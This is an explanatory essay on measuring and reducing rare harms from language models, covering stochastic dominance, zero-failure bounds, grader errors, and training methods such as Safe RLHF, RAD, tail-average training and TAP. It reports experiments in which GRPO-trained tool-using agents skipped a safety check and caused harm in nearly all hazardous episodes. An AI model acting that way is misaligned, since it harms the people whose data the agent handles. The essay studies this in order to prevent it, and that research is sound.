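*Risk Aware Benchmarking* also compared the toxicity of five models released in 2023. The researchers sampled ten completions for each of about 10,000 toxic prompts and 10,000 harmless ones, giving about 200,000 completions per model. An automatic service, the Perspective API, rated the text for toxicity, severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

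Sampling several completions per prompt makes this design more likely to catch rare failures. If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing a toxic completion, ten samples will include at least one 40% of the time, while a model set to always give the same response may never produce one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that safety tests should spend part of their budget on low-probability outputs instead of certifying a model from one deterministic response to each prompt.

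The rankings are hard to interpret. The table gives the second-order ranks for prompt and completion rated together, where 1 is the least toxic.

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | MPT 30B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Harmless | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Falcon came last on both toxic and harmless prompts but second when the researchers combined them. If Llama 2 70B strictly dominated Falcon on each kind of prompt, it would also dominate on any mixture of the two. Violation ratios and Borda counts don't have this property, and pooling the prompts also changes the ranks in step 1, so a reversal is possible. One this large could also come from a calculation error. Either way, it weakens the paper's conclusion that larger Llama models were more toxic, which was based on the combined prompts. On toxic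 prompts alone, the largest model ranked as the least toxic.

### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a tester reads 5,000 responses and finds no severe harm. If the true rate of harm is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^5000, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.06%. So the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.06%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of responses read. For a service that answers a million requests a day, it allows up to 600 severely harmful responses daily.

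| Responses tested without a failure | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful responses per million that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These bounds assume that the responses are independent. If harm depends mostly on the prompt, ten responses to each of 500 prompts give little more information than one response to each, and the bound is closer to 0.6% than to 0.06%.

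Comparing two policies' harm rates takes even more data than bounding one. If one policy causes harm once in 10,000 responses and another once in 20,000, a tester needs about 470,000 responses from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A dominance test doesn't avoid this limit, and its confidence statements can hide it. For example, a policy might score 61 except on one response in 10,000, which causes a catastrophe and scores −20,000. Its mean is about 59, so policy A, which always scores 60, has both a better mean and a better worst case, and second-order dominates it. But a sample of 5,000 responses has a 61% chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case the risky policy appears to score 61 every time and to dominate A. Bootstrapping doesn't reveal the problem, because resampling identical scores always returns the same scores.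 Comparing mean rewards on this sample gives the same wrong ranking, so the error comes from the sample rather than from the choice between means and dominance.

### Errors by graders and unrepresentative prompts

Large tests produce too many responses for people to read, so they rely on automatic graders. The graders' mistakes matter most when harm is rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If a policy causes harm once in 10,000 responses, a million responses will include 100 harmful ones. The grader flags 90 of these and about 1,000 harmless ones, for a total of about 1,090, so more than 90% of the responses in the policy's apparent worst tail are harmless. For a policy with half as many harmful responses, the grader flags about 1,045, only 4% fewer.

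People can review the flagged responses and remove the false alarms. Missed harms are much harder to find. There are only about ten among nearly a million unflagged responses, so a tester reviewing these at random would need to read about 100,000 to find one. If the grader catches only half the harmful responses, a test of 5,000 responses with no flags gives an upper bound of 0.12% instead of 0.06%. That correction requires knowing how often the grader misses harm, and the miss rate may be much higher for kinds of harm its developers didn't anticipate.

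The choice of prompts can also skew the ranking. Half the prompts in the toxicity experiment were toxic by design, a far higher share than most services would receive. When the researchers rated only the completions, MPT ranked first by second-order dominance on toxic prompts and on the combined set. On harmless prompts it ranked fourth, and Llama 2 7B ranked first. A developer whose users rarely send toxic prompts might therefore have reason to prefer Llama 2 7B to MPT.

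Testing risky prompts more heavily is still a good idea if the tester then weights each kind of prompt by its share of real use. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and a model refuses all 5,000 such requests in a test. Its failure rate on them is probably below 0.06%, so these requests would cause at most about six harmful responses per hundred million requests of all kinds. Reaching the same bound with prompts sampled from ordinary use would take about 50 million prompts. But the calculation covers only the risks the tester thought of, and it holds only if the test requests resemble real ones. People who want help with a weapon may rephrase a request many times or spread it over a long conversation.

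### Bounding and forecasting rare harms

Some researchers bound the worst outcomes directly instead of ranking policies. *Prompt Risk Control*, which Thomas Zollo, Todd Morrill and colleagues published in 2023, chooses among candidate prompts for a model. It calculates a high-confidence bound for each prompt, which can be on the mean, a tail average or inequality among users. The researchers tried it on open-ended chat, summaries of medical questions and code generation.

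A simple bound of this kind uses a standard inequality. It guarantees with 95% confidence that, for every score at once, the true share of responses at or below that score exceeds the observed share by no more than √(ln 20 / 2n), which is 1.7 percentage points for n = 5,000. If all 5,000 responses score 60, and no score below 0 is possible, the worst case consistent with the inequality has 1.7% of responses at 0. The average over the worst 5% is then at least 39, but the lower bound on the average over the worst 1% is 0. Counting failures gives a much tighter bound of 0.06% on how often responses score below 60, because it concerns one score instead of all of them. If a catastrophe could score −20,000, the guaranteed average over the worst 5% would drop to about −6,900, too low to help in choosing a policy. No method can bound a tail average from a sample without some limit on how bad an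 outcome can be.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control*, by Catherine Chen, Jingyan Shen and colleagues (2025), addresses differences between automatic graders' scores and human ratings. It uses human ratings to calibrate how a system acts on automatic scores, so that a tail average of human-perceived harm stays below a chosen limit with high confidence. This is safer than relying on the tail of the automatic scores. But the guarantee applies only to prompts like those in the calibration set, which must be large enough to contain information about the tail.

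Bounds of this kind don't extrapolate beyond the data. Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tried to extrapolate in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each prompt in a test, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with a specified harmful behaviour. This is more informative than recording whether one sampled response was harmful, because it can reveal a one-in-a-million risk even if the harm never appears in the test. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts rises predictably with the number of prompts, so they could forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

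In their model of the tail, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability of a harmful response is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the model predicts a highest probability of 10⁻², or 1%, among 10,000 prompts and about 10% among 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts could therefore warn of a serious failure in deployment even if it produced no harmful responses.

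Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict harmful behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. This is a substantial improvement over counting failures, but it depends on the pattern in the observed tail continuing beyond it. If a new kind of request triggers a failure unlike any in the test, the forecast will be too low. A developer can check part of this risk by forecasting from a small share of the test prompts and comparing the forecast with the results on the rest.

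## Training policies with dominance objectives

Developers can also use dominance during training to raise a policy's whole distribution of scores, not just the average. Training changes a model in small steps that reduce a number called the *loss*. Because dominance either holds or fails, developers first need a loss that falls gradually as the policy gets closer to satisfying it.

### From an order to a loss

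Suppose we want scores U to first-order dominate scores V. We can penalise every share p at which U's quantile function is lower than V's:

loss = ∫₀¹ h(Q_U(p) − Q_V(p)) dp,

where h is large for negative differences. With n samples of each, we sort both lists, subtract the lowest V from the lowest U, the second lowest from the second lowest and so on, apply h to each difference and take the average. For policies P (2, 4, 9) and Q (1, 6, 8) from the earlier cycle, the differences are 1, −2 and 1. If h(z) = max(−z, 0), which counts only shortfalls, the loss is 2/3.

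If h just counts the quantiles with a shortfall, it gives training no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the count the same. Using max(−z, 0) gives small and large shortfalls the same gradient, while squaring it gives larger shortfalls a larger gradient. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−βz)), is a smooth alternative that keeps decreasing slightly after U exceeds V.

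This loss is also the optimal value of an *optimal transport* problem, which moves one distribution onto another by pairing each score u with a score v so that the total of h(u − v) is as small as possible. Finding the best pairing is usually slow, but if the scores are single numbers and h is convex, sorting both sets and pairing them in order finds it. If u₁ ≤ u₂ and v₁ ≤ v₂, pairing in order gives the differences u₁ − v₁ and u₂ − v₂. Crossing the pairs gives u₁ − v₂ and u₂ − v₁, which have the same sum but are at least as far apart. Because h is convex, its total over the crossed pairs is at least as large, so uncrossing two pairs never raises the total. For P and Q, the sorted pairing has a total shortfall of 2, and every other pairing has at least 4.

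### Alignment via Optimal Transport

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, used this loss to train language models. Their method, *Alignment via Optimal Transport* (AOT), starts from recorded preferences, in which people or models have marked some responses as chosen and others as rejected. For each response it computes

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

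which is positive if training has made the response more likely. DPO uses the same log ratio as a stand-in for reward. AOT has two variants:

- **Unpaired:** the log ratios of chosen responses should dominate those of rejected responses. The two sets can come from different prompts, so this variant also works when people have rated each response separately.
- **Paired:** for each prompt, AOT computes log [π(y₊|x) / π(y₋|x)], which measures how strongly the model favours the chosen response y₊ over the rejected one y₋. The distribution of this number under the new policy should dominate its distribution under the reference model.

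Exact dominance is hard to train for, so Melnyk and colleagues relax it to the logistic loss, usually with β = 0.01.

DPO pairs each chosen response with the rejected response to the same prompt, while unpaired AOT applies the same kind of loss to responses paired by rank. Because sorting finds the pairing with the lowest loss, AOT's loss on a batch is never higher than the loss from the original pairs. AOT therefore sets a weaker requirement than DPO. A policy that favours the chosen response in every original pair also satisfies unpaired dominance, but a policy can satisfy dominance and still favour many rejected responses over the chosen responses to the same prompts.

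Neither variant compares the outcomes the policy will produce. Suppose training halves the probability of every chosen response and quarters that of every rejected one. The chosen log ratios are then all −0.69 and the rejected ones all −1.39, so dominance holds. But the lost probability has gone to responses that nobody rated, and some of these could be harmful.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Merlinite-7B, a small open model, on more than 60,000 preference pairs. They compared AOT with DPO and two related methods, KTO and IPO, on AlpacaEval. The table shows win rates from two judges, with standard deviations over four training runs for the second judge.

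| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 17.1% | 28.8% |
| KTO | 24.9% | 33.8% ± 1.2 |
| DPO | 27.4% | 39.2% ± 2.4 |
| IPO | 27.7% | 45.7% ± 1.6 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9% | 46.8% ± 1.5 |
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3% | 48.1% ± 0.4 |

The main evidence for AOT, a distributional method, is its win rate against a fixed baseline. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, it did about as well as the other methods. Melnyk and colleagues also trained a model on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, but they evaluated it on the same six tests, none of which measures how often a model gives harmful responses.

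It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from dominance. With β = 0.01, the logistic loss is nearly a straight line when log ratios differ by much less than 100, so AOT may come close to comparing means, as Rioux and colleagues' joint test may have done. Log ratios for long responses can differ enough for the curvature to matter. Win rates did rise with larger batches, which represent the distributions better, but larger batches can also help training for other reasons. Pairing responses at random instead of by rank would show how much the sorting contributes.

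### Safe RLHF and its constraint on the mean

To apply dominance to a policy's own outcomes, developers have to score fresh responses during training. *Safe RLHF*, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, already does this with two graders, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. It maximises average reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, subject to

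average cost ≤ τ.

As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, training maximises the average of r − λ(c − τ), where r is the reward, c is the cost (a measure of harm) and τ is the limit on average cost. Training also adjusts λ, raising it when the average cost exceeds τ so that harm counts for more.

A limit on average cost can still allow rare, severe harm. If a policy's responses have a cost of −20 in 99% of cases and 900 in the other 1%, the average is −10.8, which satisfies a limit of −10. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains with a pessimistic version of the limit and then tests the finished model against a confidence bound. This guards against sampling error but still limits only the average cost.

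### Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Their method is *Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance* (RAD), and the reference policy is the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. High costs are bad, so the worst outcomes are now at the right-hand end of the quantile function, and a safer policy has a lower curve. We can split the difference between the two curves into two areas:

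gain = ∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq

worsening = ∫₀¹ max(Q_π(q) − Q_ref(q), 0) dq

The gain covers the quantiles at which the new policy costs less than the reference, and the worsening covers those at which it costs more. The new policy dominates if the worsening is zero and the gain is positive. RAD instead requires only that

gain ≥ κ

for some chosen κ, so it sets no limit on the worsening.

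The basic version of RAD requires only that the gain be at least κ, which is a weaker constraint than Safe RLHF's. The gain minus the worsening equals the reduction in average cost, so a Safe RLHF limit set κ below the reference policy's average requires gain − worsening ≥ κ. Every policy that meets this limit also meets RAD's, but the converse is false. Suppose the reference policy always costs 0, and a new policy costs −24 in 95% of cases and 1,000 in the other 5%. The gain is 22.8, which satisfies RAD's constraint for κ = 10, but the worsening is 50, so the average cost rises to 27.2.

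### Weighting the worst quantiles

RAD can also give some quantiles more weight than others, which connects it to *spectral risk measures*. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of cost quantiles,

ρ = ∫₀¹ w(q) Q(q) dq,

in which the weights w(q) are never negative, never fall as q moves towards the worst costs, and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst tenth gives a tail average.

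The table applies the weights from Chittepu and colleagues' experiments to policy B, which scores 70 in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest. The cost is the negative of the score, and the results are converted back to scores, so policy A gets 60 under every weighting.

| Weighting | w(q) | Weight on the worst tenth | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 10% | 66.5 |
| Wang | Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + 0.7), rescaled | 14% | 64.9 |
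| Linear | 2q | 19% | 63.2 |
| Power | 3q² | 27% | 60.02 |
| Exponential | 3e^(3q) / (e³ − 1) | 27% | 59.7 |
| CVaR | 10 above q = 0.9, otherwise 0 | 100% | 35 |

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The power and exponential weightings look almost the same, yet B narrowly beats A under the power weighting and loses under the exponential one. A developer who picks a weighting therefore makes the judgement about severity that dominance doesn't settle. A seventh variant, *value at risk* (VaR), puts its weight around the 90th percentile. It isn't a spectral risk measure, because the weight falls again beyond that point. If all the weight were exactly at the 90th percentile, B would get 70, since its severe harms are all in the worst 5%.

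Chittepu and colleagues describe weighted dominance as a universal way to control spectral risk because developers can choose any weighting, but each model is trained for only one weighting. One policy is at least as good as another on every spectral risk measure exactly when it has second-order dominance over the other, because these measures are all mixtures of tail averages.

For a single weighting, they prove that the reduction in ρ equals the weighted gain minus the weighted worsening. Requiring a weighted gain of at least κ therefore guarantees a reduction of κ only if the weighted worsening is zero. In the example above, the new policy's gain under the CVaR weighting is 12, which satisfies κ = 10, even though the average cost of its worst tenth of responses rises from 0 to 488.

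Chittepu and colleagues state this condition and say that the worsening typically approaches zero as training converges. They report only the gain minus the worsening, so readers can't check this claim. Training on cost alone would tend to produce a policy that dominates its starting point, as ideal reward training does, but RAD also trains for helpfulness, which can raise some costs. A direct limit on the worsening, combined with a limit on average cost, would come closer to the stated aim.

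### How RAD computes its updates

RAD repeats four steps during training:

1. Sample responses, score them with the cost model and summarise the scores by N cost quantiles.
2. For each quantile, calculate how much the gain would increase if the policy's cost there fell slightly.
3. Credit each response with its reward, plus λ times the sum of these sensitivities over all quantiles at or above its own cost.
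4. Make responses with relatively high credit more likely, and increase λ if the gain is below κ.

The second step uses a smoothed form of optimal transport, which spreads each match over several quantiles so that the sensitivities change gradually. Without smoothing, and with equal weights, the sensitivity is 1/N wherever the policy's cost is already lower than the reference's and 0 wherever it is higher. Quantiles that have become worse than the reference therefore add nothing to the credit, so training does not directly correct them.

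The third step uses an approximation that weakens the method in the tail. The exact formula for a response's effect on a quantile divides by the density of costs at that quantile. Where costs are sparse, as they usually are in the tail, a small shift in probability therefore moves the quantile a long way. Chittepu and colleagues leave this factor out because the density is unknown.

Suppose the weights are equal and the policy costs less than the reference at every quantile. With the density included, a response of cost c gets credit equal to the highest possible cost minus c, so credit falls as severity rises. Without the density, the credit is the share of the policy's responses that cost at least c. This is a rank, so the worst response in a sample gets the same credit whether it costs 50 or 1,000. Unequal weights change how credit depends on rank, but a response's credit still doesn't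 reflect its severity. The actual costs still affect λ and determine which quantiles beat the reference. Comparison-based training loses the same information, which is why it can favour an action with a lower mean.

### What the RAD experiments show

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with reward and cost models fitted to BeaverTails. They set κ to 10 for RAD and τ to −10 for Safe RLHF. These settings match because the reference policy's average cost was about 0. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs. The middle columns use an arbitrary scale, on which a positive number means the RAD variant had a lower cost than Safe RLHF.

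| RAD variant | Safe responses | Reduction in mean cost | Reduction in weighted cost | HarmBench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% ± 5 | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 49.1% |
| VaR | 88% ± 10 | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 53.9% |
| CVaR | 97% ± 0 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | 56.6 ± 10.4 | 51.9% |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 52.7% |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | 5.7 ± 5.0 | 27.9 ± 15.0 | 49.6% |
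| Power | 96% ± 1 | −3.5 ± 6.3 | 9.5 ± 8.7 | 54.9% |
| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 8.2 ± 11.0 | 22.2 ± 10.0 | 54.1% |

Before reinforcement learning, 55% of the model's responses were safe according to the cost model. Safe RLHF raised this to 93%, and five of the seven RAD variants did better. The CVaR variant reduced unsafe responses to 3%, compared with 7% for Safe RLHF. The uniform and VaR variants had lower averages than Safe RLHF, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent.

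The share of safe responses compares two cost distributions only at the line between safe and unsafe, so it doesn't show which policy has the lower cost at other quantiles. Chittepu and colleagues call their main measure the "dominance difference", but when the quantiles have equal weight, it is just the difference in mean cost. The CVaR variant made the worst responses less harmful, but its mean cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, so it can't dominate Safe RLHF. Its responses also won fewer comparisons for helpfulness. The uniform, Wang and exponential variants had lower mean costs on average, so they may dominate Safe RLHF, but establishing that would require comparing the costs at every quantile.

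HarmBench, a collection of adversarial requests for harmful help, provides a more independent test because neither the graders nor the policies had trained on it. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judged which of two responses was less harmful. Counting ties as half a win, the uniform and Wang variants were slightly behind Safe RLHF, while the other five won between 52% and 55% of comparisons. Win, tie and loss rates often varied by several points between runs, so most of these leads are weak evidence. Win rates also can't show whether the worst responses became less severe.

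The two methods also used different training algorithms. RAD compared two sampled responses to each prompt, while Safe RLHF trained a separate network to predict future reward. This could account for part of the difference. The strictness of the limits could too, since Safe RLHF might also have produced more than 93% safe responses with a lower τ. To isolate the benefit of comparing distributions, researchers would need to use the same algorithm for both methods and try several values of τ.

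### Training on a tail average

Developers can maximise the average of a policy's worst outcomes instead of comparing the policy with a reference at every quantile. For each prompt, *Risk-Averse RLHF*, which Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, over the worst share p of responses. It then maximises the mean of these averages across prompts.

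Calculating the tail separately for each prompt avoids one problem with RAD, which pools costs from all prompts. If a reward model's zero point differs between prompts, each prompt's tail average shifts by a constant, which doesn't change the comparison between policies. But the method only accounts for variation between responses to the same prompt. If policy C fails on every attempt at a fifth of the prompts and never on the others, each prompt's tail average equals its mean, so the method adds no information beyond the average reward used in ordinary training.

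The developer has to choose p before training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train one model that takes p as an input. They use the formula

tail average = max over t of [t − E[max(t − X, 0)] / p],

which is the earlier formula for the generalised Lorenz curve divided by p. A second network learns the best threshold t for each prompt and each p, while the policy learns to reduce its average shortfall below that threshold.

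The experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, with one task that penalised harmful responses and another that rewarded positive film reviews. The table shows tail averages, where higher is better.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
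| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the safety task, training on the worst 10% gave better results over both the worst 20% and the worst 80%. On film reviews, it improved the worst results but lowered the broader average, although those scores varied widely between runs. The adjustable model matched or beat both fixed models at each setting. With this model, the choice of p can wait until the model is in use, but someone still has to make it, and Liu and colleagues say that no field using tail averages has an agreed procedure for doing so.

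Tail averages can also guide a model without retraining it. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) combines a tail average with expected cost to steer sampling in diffusion models, which generate outputs by gradually removing noise.

### Training with a risk-averse utility

Another option is to choose one risk-averse utility function and maximise its average. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, do this for agents that use software tools, with the *entropic risk*

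(1/β) log E[exp(βr)], where β < 0.

This is the certain reward that someone with an exponential utility function would value as much as the policy's uncertain reward. A more negative β means greater aversion to risk. Policy B is worth 65.1 at β = −0.01 and 50.8 at β = −0.05, so it beats A's 60 in the first case and loses in the second. The measure never contradicts second-order dominance, and unlike dominance, it ranks every pair of policies.

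Their tasks are ordinary requests, such as changing or deleting data, but a small share of episodes contain a hidden hazard. Checking first avoids the harm but slightly lowers the reward every time. The table shows how often hazardous episodes ended in harm on Dong and colleagues' SafeTask benchmark, where about 12% of episodes are hazardous.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
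| Before reinforcement learning | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO with a limit on the harm rate | 99.1% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| GRPO with penalties multiplied by 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

Training with GRPO led all three models to skip the check, while TAP made them safer than they were before training. The TAP models also completed at least 94% of tasks in episodes without a hazard, so they didn't become safer by refusing to act. But they still caused harm in most hazardous episodes.

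TAP keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, then gives exponentially more weight to the worst attempts in each group. This helps only if groups usually contain a failure. In Yu's example of a safe action and a risky one, when half the attempts in a group of eight are risky, the risky attempts' total credit averages +2.1 under GRPO and +1.2 under TAP with β = −2, so both methods favour the risky action. When half the attempts in a group of sixteen are risky, the averages are +2.4 under GRPO and −1.2 under TAP, so only TAP favours the safe action. Dong and colleagues made failures common in training by drawing hazardous episodes 40% of the time, then reweighted those episodes to match their real frequency. Developers can do this only for hazards they already know how to create.

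Dong and colleagues attribute GRPO's failure to maximising the mean and argue that a larger penalty doesn't fix it. But the larger penalty had little effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. They acknowledge that if training used the raw rewards, a larger penalty could make it favour checking. They tested TAP without the division, but they didn't test mean-reward training with larger penalties and no division, so their experiments don't show that maximising the mean of properly scaled rewards would have failed.

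## The case for comparing policies by expected value

The TAP experiments don't rule out a simpler remedy, which is to give severe harms scores that reflect how bad they are and then compare policies by their mean scores. Three arguments support this approach, based on what the scores mean, how many conversations a policy will be used in, and risks that the developer's choice doesn't affect.

### Scores that already include severity

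The argument from expected utility has two premises:

1. The score of each outcome measures how good or bad that outcome is, including how severe any harm is.
2. When outcomes are uncertain, we should rank policies by the average of these scores.

If both are true, the policy with the higher mean is better. In that case, if a mean hides severe harm, the scores are wrong, and the developer should correct them instead of switching to another way of ranking policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents maximising expected utility as the orthodox rule, though it adds that the rule may seem infeasible in ethical contexts.

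Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, distinguishes two versions of this view. The first starts from the value of each outcome. If every life matters equally, saving a hundred lives is worth a hundred times as much as saving one, and we should maximise the expected number saved. The second starts from preferences between risky options, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require to be consistent with one another. Utilities are then any numbers whose averages rank the options in the order of those preferences.

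A developer could build utilities of the second kind by asking reviewers how high the risk of severe harm would have to be to cancel out the benefit of a good answer, which scores 70, over a dull one, which scores 60. If they say 1 in 1,000, severe harm must score −9,930, because 0.999 × 70 + 0.001 × (−9,930) = 60. Policy B's mean then falls to −430, far below A's. The two means are equal when severe harm scores −130, which corresponds to a tolerable risk of 1 in 20.

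The mean is almost by definition the right criterion for scores like these, because the scores already include the reviewers' attitude to risk. For the same reason, reviewers can't use the mean to decide how cautious to be. As Tarsney points out, someone can prefer a 51% chance of saving ten lives to a 50% chance of saving a thousand without violating the axioms.

The first premise rarely holds in practice. Reward models may give a dangerous error little more weight than a spelling mistake. Careful reviewers can also disagree enormously about how to score severe harm. If a second group would tolerate a risk of only 1 in a million, it must score severe harm at about −10 million. If a policy like B fails once in 100,000 responses, the first group prefers it to A, but the second group prefers A.

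First-order dominance is useful here because it doesn't require the weights. Both groups prefer B to C because B dominates C, even though they disagree about severity.

A defender of the mean can reply that dominance doesn't help to choose between A and B, so a developer who releases either one needs a view about the weights anyway. This is a good reply, but it supports averaging only scores that someone has deliberately set to reflect severity, not whatever scores a reward model produces.

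### Giving the worst cases extra weight

Some people reject the second premise. Many people would rather have a million dollars for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function gives the preferred option the higher average utility in both cases, a conflict known as the *Allais paradox*.

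Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that such preferences can be rational. Two people may agree about how good and how likely every outcome is, but still differ in how much they care about what happens in the worse cases. In Buchak's theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, we order the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and calculate

u(x₁) + Σ r(P(X ≥ xᵢ)) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

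where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, then add each further improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. The function r never decreases and runs from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that aren't guaranteed count for less.

In Buchak's example, someone can take a stable job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has possible utilities of 1, 4, 6 and 7, with probabilities of 20%, 50%, 29% and 1%. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the stable job's. With the risk function r(p) = p², the start-up's risk-weighted value is only 3.10, so the stable job is clearly better.

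Buchak's rule respects first-order dominance because if, for every score, one policy is at least as likely as another to reach it, each of that policy's weights is also at least as high. Easwaran extends the rule to include *maximin* preferences, which put the worst possible outcome first, and shows that the extended rule still satisfies dominance. Someone who accepts first-order dominance can therefore give the worst cases any amount of extra weight.

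With r(p) = p² and the original scores, a policy's value is the average of the worse of two independent outcomes. B's value is 70 × 0.95² = 63.2, still above A's 60. With r(p) = p⁴, B's value falls to 57.0, below A's. These values are spectral risk measures, like the weightings used in RAD.

In Buchak's theory, r(p) = p² roughly doubles the weight that expected utility gives to rare disasters, and r(p) = p⁴ roughly quadruples it. But the two groups of reviewers disagreed about the severity of the same harm by a factor of about 1,000. So unless a developer is extremely risk-averse, the score for a catastrophe will usually matter more than the choice between Buchak's theory and expected utility.

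### Repetition over millions of conversations

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a bet with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Together, a hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of losing money.

Buchak's theory can explain this pattern. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma (2019) calculates that with r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money, a single bet is worth −$25, but a series of three or more is worth accepting. As the series grows, the value per bet approaches the expected gain of $50. Thoma uses this result against Buchak, arguing that because people face risky choices throughout their lives, someone who plans for all of them together should behave almost as if they were maximising expected utility.

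Wilkinson proves in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that if one option has a higher mean than another and the risk function r is continuous, then enough independent repetitions of the first have a higher risk-weighted value than the same number of repetitions of the second. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer us to consistently choose the option with the highest expected value.

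This argument fits language models better than people. A popular assistant may hold millions of conversations in a day, which weakens the common objection that nobody faces an endless series of gambles. Thoma also has to assume that someone who would accept a hundred bets as a package should accept each one as it comes, even if they would refuse any single bet on its own. A developer doesn't need this assumption, because releasing a policy settles how it will behave in all of its conversations at once.

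Even so, "enough" repetitions can be a very large number. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101 people. Wilkinson says that with r(p) = p², the gamble becomes better after 11 repetitions, but Buchak's formula gives about 320,000. For someone with the utility function −exp(−k × total), repetition never changes the ranking of policies, because the expected utility of many independent conversations is a product of identical factors.

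The repetition argument also assumes that failures are roughly independent, that later gains can make up for losses, and that only the total matters.

Suppose policy B holds a million conversations. In one version, each conversation independently has a 5% chance of severe harm. In the other, there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes every conversation fail.

| | Conversations fail independently | Conversations all fail together |
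|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Standard deviation | 218 | 217,945 |
| Chance of no failures | Practically 0 | 95% |
| Chance that policy A would have a higher total score | Practically 0 | 5% |
| B's value per conversation with r(p) = p² | 66.5 | 63.2 |
| B's value per conversation with r(p) = p⁴ | 66.5 | 57.0 |

Over a million conversations with independent failures, B's average score is almost certain to be within 0.1 points of 66.5, so even a strongly risk-averse developer would choose it over A's 60. But if the failures all happen together, B's average is 70 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise, which is the same gamble as a single conversation.

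Real deployments are probably somewhere in between. All copies of a model share the same weights, so if someone publishes a prompt that defeats its safeguards, the prompt may work in every copy. If the correlation between any two conversations' failures is just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 21,800 failures, a hundred times what it would be if failures were independent. Adding more conversations would hardly reduce the standard deviation as a share of the total.

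A defender of expected value can reply that both versions have the same mean, so someone who accepts the expected-utility argument should be indifferent between them. That may be right, but the reply relies on that argument. When failures happen together, repetition gives a risk-averse developer no additional reason to choose policies by their mean.

Samuelson's colleague could win back a lost $100 on the next bet. But if a failure kills someone or forces the developer to shut the service down, later conversations can't undo it. With a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million independent conversations is 63%. We could include everything lost after a shutdown in the score for that failure, but the score would then depend on when the failure happened, so no fixed score for each response would be correct.

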